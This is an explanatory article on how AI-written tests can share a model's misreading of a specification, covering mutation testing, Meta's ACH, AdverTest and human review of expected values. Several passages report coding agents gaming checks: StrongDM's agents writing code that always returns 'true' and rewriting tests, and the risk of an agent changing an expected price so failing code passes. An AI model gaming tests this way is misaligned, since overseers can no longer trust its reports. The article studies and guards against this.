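Withholding the details of the failure usually reduced the damage. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned only that its program had failed, it ended at 86.6 percent on HumanEval+ instead of 79.3, presumably because it never saw the wrong expected value. Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried showing the models how the program's variables changed as it ran on the test inputs, without an expected output or a verdict. After two rounds, all four models had gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval+, three gained 0.6 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.8. The gains are small but fit the earlier evidence that models are better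 at choosing inputs than at working out the right results.

### Tests that coding agents write as they work

Coding agents can also run a project's existing tests, inspect values and ignore a test they distrust, so a wrong test may do less harm. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agents could choose whether to write test files.

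Writing more tests was not associated with solving more issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4 percent of the issues and solved 71.8 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. Because the models also differ in general ability, Chen, Peng and colleagues then changed the instructions. They asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to, then compared each model with its own earlier runs.

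| Model | New instruction | Issues solved, before and after | Change in input tokens | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359, 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371, 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317, 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300, 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the changes in issues solved is statistically significant, and neither are the changes in Gemini's token use. The token savings for Kimi and DeepSeek are large and clear. But the experiment doesn't show that their tests were useless, because the 95 percent interval for the change in issues solved runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2 for Kimi, and from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 2.2 for DeepSeek. Where these two models stopped writing test files, 91 issues went from solved to unsolved and 59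 went the other way. This is weak evidence of a small loss, since the models chose where to follow the instruction and those issues may not be typical.

GPT-5.2's total did not change because it solved 27 new issues but failed 27 that it had previously solved. With one run per instruction, nobody can tell how much of this was chance.

The contents of the test files may explain why they mattered so little. Across five models, the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions. An agent that prints the price at 20 kg still has to judge whether $5 is right, but it hasn't committed to a wrong answer beforehand. Between 51 and 60 percent of the assertions required an exact value, which can mislead a repair in the way described above. The agents had access to the projects' own tests throughout, so the experiment measures what new test files add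 to existing ones.

### Anchoring agreement to known answers

In *BACE*, Silva and Perera (2026) argue that generated tests are worth using if a few known answers constrain them. Contest problems usually come with one to three worked examples, which BACE treats as certainly correct. It initially gives every generated program and test a 20 percent chance of being correct, then updates these chances by Bayes' rule as programs pass or fail tests.

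If a program fails a worked example, BACE lowers its estimated chance of being right to zero. BACE assumes that a wrong program passes a given example one time in five, so passing one raises a program's chance from 20 to 56 percent. BACE then updates the chance that each generated test is right, based on which programs pass it. A test rises from 20 to 49 percent if the 56 percent program passes it, and falls from 20 to 17 percent if a program that failed the example passes it. A damping factor can make these changes smaller. The model then revises the programs and the tests in alternating rounds, and BACE returns the program with the highest chance of being right.

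A worked example helps as an anchor only if it triggers the fault. In the parcel case, one at 20 kg would eliminate the six wrong programs, and no remaining program would pass the tests that expect $9. One at 10 kg would eliminate nothing, because all ten programs pass it, and most of the programs would still contain the misreading.

Silva and Perera compared BACE with other methods on 80 contest problems published after March 2025. AgentCoder repairs code using generated tests, which it treats as correct. CodeSIM plans and simulates the program instead of generating tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

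| Method | GPT-5-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45.0 | 57.5 | 11.3 |
| AgentCoder | 57.5 | 52.1 | 11.3 |
| CodeSIM | 64.2 | 67.5 | 24.2 |
| BACE | 66.7 | 72.5 | 29.6 |

Trusting the generated tests helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to the third. BACE scored highest with all three, but the generated tests account for only part of its gain. On the 37 hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 26.1 percent in one attempt and 41.4 percent when BACE revised a population of programs using only the worked examples. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised this to 44.1 percent, and revising the tests as well raised it to 49.6 percent. Adding and revising the tests together gained about three problems, and results varied by several points between runs. Silva and Perera kept the worked examples in every version of BACE they tested, so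 they did not measure how much anchoring to those examples contributes.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho and Wang, 2026) describes a simpler method that uses the examples only to discard failing programs, then looks for agreement among the rest. The filter comes first because models "can also produce correlated wrong solutions". With ten programs per problem, the method raised average accuracy from 75.4 to 82.6 percent on HumanEval+ and from 56.5 to 64.7 percent on LiveCodeBench.

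### A limit on repeated testing

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, ask how far a model can get by writing code and tests, running them and trying again. They split the true value of a program into an observable part, the share of the model's own tests that it passes, and a hidden part that corrects for whatever those tests get wrong. Their main result on repair bounds the total expected shortfall from the best solution over T rounds:

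total shortfall ≤ β√(T × Γ) + T × Δ.

Here β depends on the number of possible answers, and Γ measures the model's accumulated uncertainty about how its code and tests will run. Δ is the loss that would remain even if the model knew every test result in advance. Dividing by T gives a bound on the average shortfall per round, β√(Γ/T) + Δ. The first term shrinks with more rounds as long as Γ grows more slowly than T, but Δ stays the same. If a request doesn't specify the price at 20 kg and both prices are equally likely, Δ is 0.5, and running more tests cannot reduce it.

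The proof assumes that the model performs Thompson sampling, trying each answer with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. Menet and colleagues argue that training on code pushes models towards this behaviour, but they describe the result as a qualitative characterisation rather than a guarantee. The proof also assumes that the observable and hidden parts are independent. That is hard to reconcile with their definitions, because a program is either right or wrong, and the hidden part is the difference between that outcome and the observable part.

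Another limitation, more important for shared errors, is that the bound covers ambiguity in the request but not a confident misreading of it. The expectations in the bound use the model's own probabilities. If the model assigns probability 1 to an incorrect reading in which a 20 kg parcel costs $9, Δ is zero under those probabilities, even though every program it writes is wrong.

Menet and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3-235B over ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

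| Problems | First round | Tenth round, own tests | Tenth round, correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 33.4 | 33.1 | 63.8 |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum computing) | 53.0 | 56.2 | 72.3 |
| LeetCodeDataset (puzzles) | 24.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

The model's own tests were as useful as correct ones on the LeetCode problems, whose descriptions typically include worked examples, but did not help at all on BigCodeBenchHard. Menet and colleagues take the gap between the last two columns as an estimate of Δ. This probably overstates the ambiguity, because the model could see the same correct tests that were used to score it. In a more direct check, they added descriptions of the expected behaviour, with examples where available, to the quantum-computing problems, and the gain over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. The quality of the tests also matters. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1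 wrote much worse tests and gained almost nothing from them on any of the three sets.

All of this concerns unintentional mistakes, not an agent that alters tests, or fits code to them, to get a pass. Menet and colleagues looked for signs that Qwen3 was weakening its tests over the ten rounds and found little. The test suites did not shrink much on any of the three problem sets, and the share of passing programs that were correct stayed fairly stable, going from 41 to 38 percent on BigCodeBenchHard. Between the fourth and tenth rounds on that set, the model increasingly settled on its answers, with the chance that two successive programs behaved identically rising from 56 to 73 percent, but the share of problems solved ended where it had begun.

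## Mutation testing and what its score means

Whether generated tests help to choose or repair a program depends on how good the tests are. One way to judge them is the mutation score, a stricter measure than coverage. But mutation testing treats the existing code as correct, which is a serious limitation when a model may have made the same mistake in both the code and its tests.

### Four mutants of the parcel program

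A mutation-testing tool first runs all the tests on the unchanged program. If any test fails, the analysis has to stop, as *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016) explains, because the tool could not tell the effects of its own changes from those of a fault that was already there. If every test passes, the tool continues as follows:

1. It copies the program and changes one thing in the copy, such as a comparison or a constant. This copy is a mutant.
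2. It runs the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant has survived.
3. It repeats this for every change that its rules allow, then divides the number of killed mutants by the total. The result is the mutation score.

The faulty parcel program charges $9 instead of $5 at exactly 20 kg. Suite A does not test that weight, and suite B tests it against the wrong price. Here are four mutants of the faulty program.

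| Change to the program | Prices at 10, 20 and 30 kg | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5, $9, $9 | passes | passes |
| "below 20" becomes "up to 20" | $5, $5, $9 | survives | killed |
| "below 20" becomes "above 20" | $9, $9, $5 | killed | killed |
| 5 becomes 6 | $6, $9, $9 | killed | killed |
| 9 becomes 10 | $5, $10, $10 | killed | killed |

Suite A scores 75 percent and suite B scores 100 percent. But suite B scores higher because it rejects the first mutant, which is the correct program.

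Suite C correctly checks for $5 at 20 kg, but that test fails on the unchanged program, so the suite gets no score. Some tools drop failing tests and continue, which would turn suite C into suite A and give it 75 percent. The suite that enforces the fault therefore scores best, and the only suite that detects it gets a lower score or none. If somebody corrected the program first, suite C would kill all four of the corresponding mutants, and suite B would have the test that fails before mutation begins.

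This is because a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, regardless of the specification. If the carrier had meant "under 20 kg", the program and suite B would both be right, and the score would still be 100 percent. A mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, whether or not their expected values are correct.

### What to do with a surviving mutant

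The list of surviving mutants is often more useful than the score. For suite A, the only survivor is the change from "below 20" to "up to 20", which makes no test fail. This shows that no test checks the price at exactly 20 kg, but it doesn't show what that price should be. The developer finds in the specification that it is $5 and adds a test that expects $5. The test fails, which reveals the fault.

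The outcome is different if a tool gives the same survivor to a model and prompts it to write a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The two programs differ only at 20 kg, where the original charges $9 and the mutant charges $5, so the test must accept $9 and reject $5. No matter how capable the model is, it can meet the request only by writing suite B's test.

When the original program is correct, the same request produces a good test. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that checks dates. One mutant changes "day < 1" to "day <= 1", so it rejects the first of the month. Models commonly tested day 0 and days from 2 upwards but often left out day 1, the only day that kills this mutant. One suite in the experiments had 100 percent line and branch coverage but a mutation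 score of 4 percent. The paper's tool, MutGen, puts the mutants into the prompt, and for the date program it raised the score to 70 percent with 13 tests.

### Equivalent mutants

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If parcels come only in whole kilograms, changing "below 20" to "below 19.5" changes no price, so no test can kill the mutant. These equivalent mutants should not count against the tests, and the usual definition, as given in *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024), leaves them out:

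mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 72. The score is 72 / 90, or 80 percent. If the tool could not recognise the equivalent mutants, it would report 72 percent, and even perfect tests could not score above 90 percent.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so recognising equivalent mutants takes human effort or an imperfect filter. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5 to 20 percent of mutants are equivalent. A difference of a few points between two scores may therefore mean little unless both test suites ran against the same mutants.

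Unreliable tests raise the score instead, because a test that fails at random can appear to kill a mutant. In an experiment in *FlakiMe* (2019), random failures raised the score of the charting library JFreeChart from 33 to 50 percent, but the effect was smaller in projects that already scored well.

### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch mutants, which are small artificial changes to the code, also catch real faults. Two assumptions support this link. The competent programmer hypothesis, as described in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), is that most programmers write code that is correct or differs only slightly from correct code. The coupling effect is that tests that detect simple faults also tend to detect complex ones.

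*Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) adds that the method assumes errors arise when programmers turn their mental model of a program into code. An AI model that misreads the specification makes its error before that step, and its code may correctly implement the wrong idea. The resulting fault can still be as small as a single comparison, as in the parcel program, but the tool then mutates the faulty code and treats the correct program as a mutant.

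Evidence is mixed on whether mutation scores predict how well tests detect real faults. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) cites three earlier studies that found mutants to be valid substitutes for real faults. But Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation between mutation score and real-fault detection largely disappeared among test suites of the same size. Larger suites tend to kill more mutants and find more real faults, so the two can rise together even if the score itself predicts little.

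Zhao, Zhou and Cohen revisited the question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), using 101,123 tests that eleven models wrote for 318 Java methods. Suite size had almost no relation to mutation score, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.10. When the models had worked from correct code, mutation scores were informative for comparing models. This helps someone choosing a model, but is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a particular suite is good enough.

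Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for tests that models wrote from faulty code. Mutation analysis can only use tests that pass, and they point out that this requirement would "exclude precisely the tests that expose the bug". Suite C's 20 kg test would be excluded for this reason.

What a mutation score means also depends on the kind of mutants used. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the tests that reveal each of 1,991 real Java bugs also detect mutants of the corrected code. The detection rate was 92.6 percent for mutants from their own method, which gives a model similar real bugs as examples, and 57.9 and 32.0 percent for mutants from two earlier ways of prompting models.

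They also measured how closely a mutant resembles a bug. If a mutant makes one set of tests fail and the bug makes another set fail, the similarity is

(tests that fail on both) / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug).

If a mutant makes four tests fail, and the bug makes only one of those four and no others fail, their similarity is 1/√4 = 0.5. The new method's mutants averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of the two earlier methods, so even good mutants imitate bugs rather loosely. The detection rates also show only that tests which find the bug tend to kill mutants, while a developer needs to know whether tests that kill mutants will find the bug.

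### A critic that attacks the survivors

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured how many surviving mutants a model can kill when it is shown them. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an initial test suite for a Python module. The rule-based tool mutmut then made the mutants, and a critic model received the survivors and wrote tests to kill them. The loop ended after four rounds, or earlier if two in a row produced no new kills. Running the tests determined whether a mutant had died, so no model judged another's work.

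The initial suites varied a good deal. For one module, five suites from the same prompt killed between 29 and 45 of 69 mutants. In the main experiment, Otterson therefore saved each initial suite and gave it to two critics, Claude Sonnet 5 again and GPT-5.6-terra, a similarly priced model from OpenAI. The table gives the average of five runs for each module.

| Module | Survivors killed by the Claude critic | Extra share killed by the GPT critic |
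|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% | 44.0 points |
| idna | 99% | 1.1 points |
| packaging | 77% | 19.5 points |
| rag-guard | 87% | 6.7 points |
| Average | 78% | 17.8 points |

The 78 percent is a large effect, with a 95 percent interval from 59 to 94, and is a good argument for showing models their surviving mutants. But four modules is a very small sample, and two of them come from Otterson's own projects.

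The gap between the critics is much less certain. Its interval runs from 3.9 to 34.7 points, and 39 of the GPT critic's 66 additional kills came from one run on the packaging module. In that run, the Claude critic's first reply broke a formatting rule and its second hit a limit of 32,000 output tokens, so neither killed any mutants. Without that run, the gap falls to 12.9 points. The graph-guard result looks more like a difference in ability, because the Claude critic killed exactly five of the ten survivors in every run, even when the tool accepted all its replies.

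An output limit had already distorted one of Otterson's results. An earlier analysis found 217 mutants that only the GPT critic killed and none that only the Claude critic killed, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The software had cut off the Claude critic's long replies at 16,000 tokens, rejected the incomplete tests and recorded no kills. The GPT critic had no such limit and wrote much less. When Otterson fixed this and reran the critic, 32 of the 217 differences disappeared. The other 185 came from a module that never produced a valid rerun, so Otterson dropped it. The corrected comparison found five mutants that only the GPT critic killed, with a p-value of 0.0625.

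Otterson says that the experiment compares configurations, meaning a model together with its provider's interface and the software that runs it. It does not show that a critic from another model family is better because it makes different errors. The loop would also be a poor test of that explanation, because every accepted test must pass on the unchanged code. The code therefore determines the expected values, and the critic mainly contributes inputs. In the first experiment, the software removed 19 tests that failed on the unchanged code, on the assumption that their expected values were wrong. That assumption is usually safe for established libraries, but less so for code that a model has just written.

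### Meta's compliance tests

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe the largest industrial use of these ideas among the tools discussed here. Their system, ACH (short for Automated Compliance Hardener), aims at one kind of fault at a time. In late 2024 they used it for privacy, with Llama 3.1 70B in every role:

1. The model receives a class (a unit of code), its existing tests and a privacy fault from Meta's history, and writes a version of the class with a similar fault.
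2. If the existing tests miss the new fault, the model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original.
3. The model writes a test that should fail on the mutant and pass on the original.
4. ACH keeps the test if it builds, passes repeatedly on the current code and catches a fault that no existing test catches.

From 10,795 classes, ACH made 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. The model classified 4,660 of them as different from the original, and ACH produced 571 tests that each killed a mutant. Nearly half of these tests, 277, added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded them. TestGen-LLM, Meta's earlier coverage-based tool, wrote tests for six times as large a share of the classes as ACH did, but killed about 2 percent of the mutants, compared with 15 percent for ACH.

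Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73 percent. The rate was 90 percent at Messenger and 56 percent at WhatsApp, and Foster and colleagues suggest that differences in team culture may explain the gap. The engineers considered only 36 percent of the tests relevant to privacy, and accepted many of the others because they covered a tricky case or untested code. They tended to reject tests that covered trivial code, added no coverage or had an unsuitable style. None of these reasons concerns the value a test expects, so the acceptance rate reflects whether the tests seemed useful more than whether they were correct.

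Equivalent mutants were common but easy to remove. When Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand, 36 percent were equivalent, compared with the 10 to 15 percent they cite for rule-based tools. In 93 cases the model had added a comment announcing a bug but changed no code. The model's own check found 47 percent of the equivalent mutants, and 79 percent of those it flagged were equivalent. Removing comments and discarding identical code first raised these figures to 96 and 95 percent. An undetected equivalent mutant only wastes computing time in ACH, because engineers see a test only after it has killed its mutant, and no test can kill an equivalent mutant.

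Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) describes ACH's tests as "guaranteed to catch those mutants". This is true because ACH runs every test on its mutant, but the guarantee doesn't cover faults already in the code. The prompt for the third step describes the current class as correct, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't detect existing faults until someone finds a way to infer the right results.

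InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta's follow-up project separates hardening tests, which guard against future regressions, from catching tests, which look for faults in new or changed code. People review the tests shortly before the change goes live. A test that expects $5 at 20 kg would be a catching test, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the test or the program is wrong.

### One model writes tests, another copy writes mutants

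In ACH, each mutant leads to at most one test. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdverTest, in which one agent writes tests and a competing agent writes mutants. They take turns, and the testing agent always goes last. The testing agent tries to kill the surviving mutants, and the mutating agent responds with new mutants near the survivors and on lines that no test has run.

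On 200 real faults from open-source Java projects, AdverTest's suites detected 66.6 percent using DeepSeek-V3.2. HITS, the strongest rival that uses a language model, detected 61.4 percent with the same model. The older tool EvoSuite detected 44.4 percent, despite having the highest coverage.

These numbers measure something different from the much lower detection rates in earlier experiments. Every tool wrote its tests from the corrected program, and Chang and colleagues then ran those tests on the faulty version. They did this because a tool given the faulty version "would simply encode the buggy behavior as expected". The 66.6 percent therefore estimates how often the tests would detect the fault if it were later introduced into a correct program, not how many faults the tools would find in code that is already wrong.

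One of their examples shows the difference. A method in JFreeChart that arranged blocks of a chart crashed if the left block was wider than its container. The fix used a "maximum" function to prevent a negative width. The mutating agent made 70 mutants of the corrected code, and two of them brought the fault back, for instance by replacing "maximum" with "minimum". Both survived, which led the testing agent to try a block that was too wide. A tool that started from the faulty code would have had no "maximum" to change. In general, a tool that alters existing lines has nothing to alter where the programmer forgot a case.

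Within those limits, the contest seems to help. Chang and colleagues tested AdverTest with parts removed or replaced, using a sample of 50 faults and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

| What the testing agent learned after its first suite | Faults detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no further rounds) | 13 | 68.6% |
| Which lines no test had run | 17 | 80.3% |
| That mutants had survived, without details | 20 | 77.5% |
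| Details of surviving rule-made mutants | 23 | 85.7% |
| Details of surviving model-made mutants | 27 | 88.2% |

Details of surviving mutants led to more detected faults than a list of untested lines did. This is some of the better evidence that killing mutants helps to catch real faults. The evidence that model-made mutants are better than rule-made ones is weaker, because the difference was four faults out of 50. Even if AdverTest had found those four and missed none that the rule-made mutants helped to find, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125.

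### Rule-made and model-made mutants

Mutation rules produce many mutants of little value. Kiele and colleagues found that mutmut made 2,841 mutants for the HumanEval problems. Of these, 1,063 did not run properly and the problems' basic tests killed another 1,473. Only 126 passed the basic tests but failed a much larger hidden set, exposing the real gaps in the basic tests that the researchers were looking for.

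Kiele and colleagues tried to get such mutants directly. They gave a model the problem statement, a correct solution and the basic tests, and asked it to introduce one subtle bug that all of those tests would miss. Another version of the prompt left out the tests. The table shows the share of mutants that exposed a gap. The first two rows are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models.

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
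|---|---|---|
| Model with the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model without the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rules (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Models are clearly better at finding what tests miss when they can see the tests, though only 31.7 percent of the mutants from the weakest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, were useful on HumanEval. The comparison with mutmut somewhat overstates the models' advantage because it uses the share of useful mutants, not their number. Gemini made one mutant per problem and got 144 useful ones on HumanEval, not many more than mutmut's 126, although several of mutmut's may have come from the same problem. The models save time because they produce fewer useless mutants to run and sort. Each useful mutant took about 37 seconds with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, compared with 54 for mutmut.

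Another 65 of Gemini's mutants passed even the hidden tests, and one of the researchers examined them by hand. Nine were equivalent to the original, and 49 contained real faults that the hidden tests had missed. The remaining seven differed from the original only where the problem statement did not specify the right answer. For example, one problem asks for a program that merges three dictionaries (tables of keys and values) but does not specify which value to keep if a key appears in more than one. Someone needs to decide what the program should do before anyone writes a test to kill such a mutant.

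This method must also start with a correct solution. If a developer gave the tool the faulty parcel program as the correct solution, along with suite A, the ideal answer to the prompt would be "up to 20", and the tool would label the correct program a subtle bug. A model might detect that the faulty program contradicts the problem statement, but Kiele and colleagues did not test that.

When the same model writes the tests and the mutants, it may also overlook the same case in both. Suppose it overlooks the 20 kg case. It then produces only the last three mutants in the parcel table. Suite A kills all three and scores 100 percent, so no surviving mutant shows that the boundary is untested. A rule that changes every comparison would produce the missing mutant even if no model had thought of it.

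How often this happens is unclear. ACH used one model in every role, and AdverTest's two agents always ran on the same model, so neither experiment shows what a second model would have added. In AdverTest's trial on 50 faults, rule-made mutants did no better than model-made ones, which suggests that shared blind spots did not outweigh the advantages of more realistic mutants.

But when Chang and colleagues adapted AdverTest to Python, the model concentrated its mutants on a few operators and left many lines that mattered for the real faults without any. When they told the mutating agent to cover those lines too, detection rose from 7 of 12 faults to 11. It may therefore be sensible to use rules to give every line and comparison a mutant, and a model to produce the more elaborate faults that rules cannot.

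## Tests designed by people

Mutation testing can reveal that no test checks the price of a 20 kg parcel, but not what that price should be. The person who set the prices knows that it is $5. A model cannot work this out from the program's output alone, and can work it out from the request only if the request covers the case.

People can also supply examples with known answers. The carrier may have last year's invoices, with prices that customers paid without complaint. Past incidents are especially useful. If a customer once demanded a refund after paying $9 for a 20 kg parcel, the complaint contains an input that triggers the fault and the correct price. A developer can turn the complaint into a test and check that it fails on the faulty code and passes after the repair.

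A test written by a person is independent of the code only if the expected value comes from this kind of knowledge. If someone runs the program, sees $9 and copies it into the test, that test is no more independent than the ones in suite B.

### Examples written before the code

The simplest way to keep the code from influencing the expected values is to write the examples before the code. Programmers call these acceptance examples, and each pairs an input with an agreed result that the finished program has to produce. Three would be enough for the parcel program: $5 at 19 kg, $5 at 20 kg and $9 at 21 kg. Writing them also exposes gaps in the request, because whoever writes the 20 kg example has to find out the price at that weight.

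The hard part is choosing the inputs. A person who gives prices only for 10 and 30 kg has written suite A. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which users found it hard to supply enough tests in advance to tell candidate programs apart. An agent that can edit the examples may also change an expected price from $5 to $9 when its code fails, so it is safer to store them where the agent cannot alter them.

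### Confirming examples that a model proposes

It is often easier to recognise a correct result than to think of an input to test. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both copies and return 1, 3, 4. Models typically write the first program. A user who wanted the second might not notice the problem in the code, but would probably notice it in the result. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so a tool should get as much information as possible from each question it asks the user.

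TiCoder, a research system from 2022 on which Lahiri worked, does this as follows:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests for one request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
3. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or about an input that the program need not handle.
4. TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer and repeats the process with the rest.

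TiCoder scores a test by counting the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. In the earlier example, six of the ten parcel programs wrongly charge $9 at 20 kg. A test that expects $9 at that weight scores 4/6, or 0.67, while a test at 10 kg scores 0 because every program passes it. TiCoder therefore asks the user about 20 kg first, and a "no" removes all six wrong programs. CodeT, which chooses by agreement, picked a wrong program from the same ten.

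But if all ten programs had contained the mistake, every test at 20 kg would have scored 0, giving TiCoder no basis for choosing one. When all the candidates share an error, TiCoder may not show the user a test that would reveal it.

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) tried the method with simulated users. One answer per problem was enough to beat CodeT on MBPP, and two were enough on HumanEval. TiCoder's first proposed test matched the intended behaviour for 61 percent of the MBPP problems and 73 percent of the HumanEval problems, so real users would have to reject many of the tests. In a later simulation with four models, Fakhoury and colleagues found that up to five answers raised the share of problems solved by about 46 percentage points. A reference program supplied those answers, so ordinary users would probably gain less.

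Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a study with 15 programmers from industry and academia. Each participant did three short tasks with three different assistants, and had to find the correct program among the model's suggestions or say that none was correct. One assistant showed five programs. Another first asked whether two proposed tests were right, and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third hid the expected outputs of those tests and asked participants to supply them.

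| Assistant | Correctness | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 0.40 | 328 s | 45 |
| Asks whether the tests are right | 0.84 | 284 s | 28 |
| Asks for the expected outputs | 0.64 | 254 s | 30 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 and both reductions in mental load are statistically significant, but the rise to 0.64 and the differences in time are not. The researchers had chosen tests that would each eliminate one or two wrong programs, so participants who answered correctly had fewer programs left to examine. TiCoder may not always find such useful tests.

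One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everybody who saw a test with the value 0 confirmed it, but when the assistant hid the value, half of the participants typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught a 3 if the model had proposed it. (In another task, though, everybody rejected a wrong value that the model had proposed.)

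So people who see the model's value may adopt it, and those who don't make mistakes of their own. A tool could ask for the user's value before revealing the model's, though none of the three assistants did. The participants who typed 3 would then have seen a 0 and had a reason to reread the task.

### How reliable approval is

A larger experiment is less encouraging. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to each judge ten model-written assertions about the results of short functions. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

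One assertion tested a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it would reject the correct result for a list that contains 5 twice. The mistake is easy to miss because the assertion seems to match the function's description. Ten programmers who thought aloud while judging assertions often compared them with the documentation clause by clause, which may be why they overlooked such errors.

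Model-written explanations did not help overall. People were less likely to judge accurately with low-quality explanations than with good ones, and their confidence was higher with low-quality explanations (4.25) than with no explanation (3.99).

Suppose a model proposes 100 assertions, of which 20 are wrong. At these rates, a reviewer approves 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The review reduces the share of wrong assertions from 20 percent to about 15 percent, but the reviewer also rejects 21 correct ones.

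These rates may be too pessimistic for the parcel program. An assertion about every possible result is harder to judge than a single price. More importantly, Kaufman and Murali's participants had not asked for the functions. They judged the assertions from the documentation and the code, and had to assume that the code was correct. The carrier's staff would know the price at 20 kg, and this knowledge is the main reason to involve a person. But experts can still miss a weak specification. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated as strong even though an empty list satisfied it for any two inputs.

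Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, uses the term "oracle overreliance" for accepting expected values that have little support. The paper has no data of its own, but some students in *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) described something similar, saying they felt less accountable for tests ChatGPT had written and were more inclined to accept them without criticism.

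A tool could instead tell people what to test and leave the writing to them. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) compared eight students who used such a tool, TestCompass, with ten who used general AI assistants. The TestCompass group spent more of its time writing and checking tests. Most measures of quality were similar, though groups this small could hide a sizeable difference. The students' tests are also not fully independent of the code, because the model has access to the code when it works out the expected outcome included in each suggestion. A student who follows the suggestion can still copy a fault from the code into a test.

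### Scenarios that the coding agent never sees

People can also hide their examples from the coding agent so that it can't edit them or write code that handles only those cases. The security software company StrongDM has described an extreme version of this arrangement. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that, under the rules of the company's AI team, people must not write or review code.

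By McCarthy's account, the agents at first took shortcuts, such as writing a program that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. They could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore adopted scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. A language model judges the outcome. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. It also built imitations of services its software depends on, including Okta, Jira and Slack, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

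This is the company's own description of its work, and it gives no figures for faults found or missed. Simon Willison, a programmer who saw the system, compared the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an external quality-assurance team. The comparison is fair only if people decide what the scenarios require. StrongDM writes on its blog that people define the scenarios, but McCarthy's account also shows an interface for curating synthetic scenarios. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no human wrote the tests that validated the code or built the imitation services.

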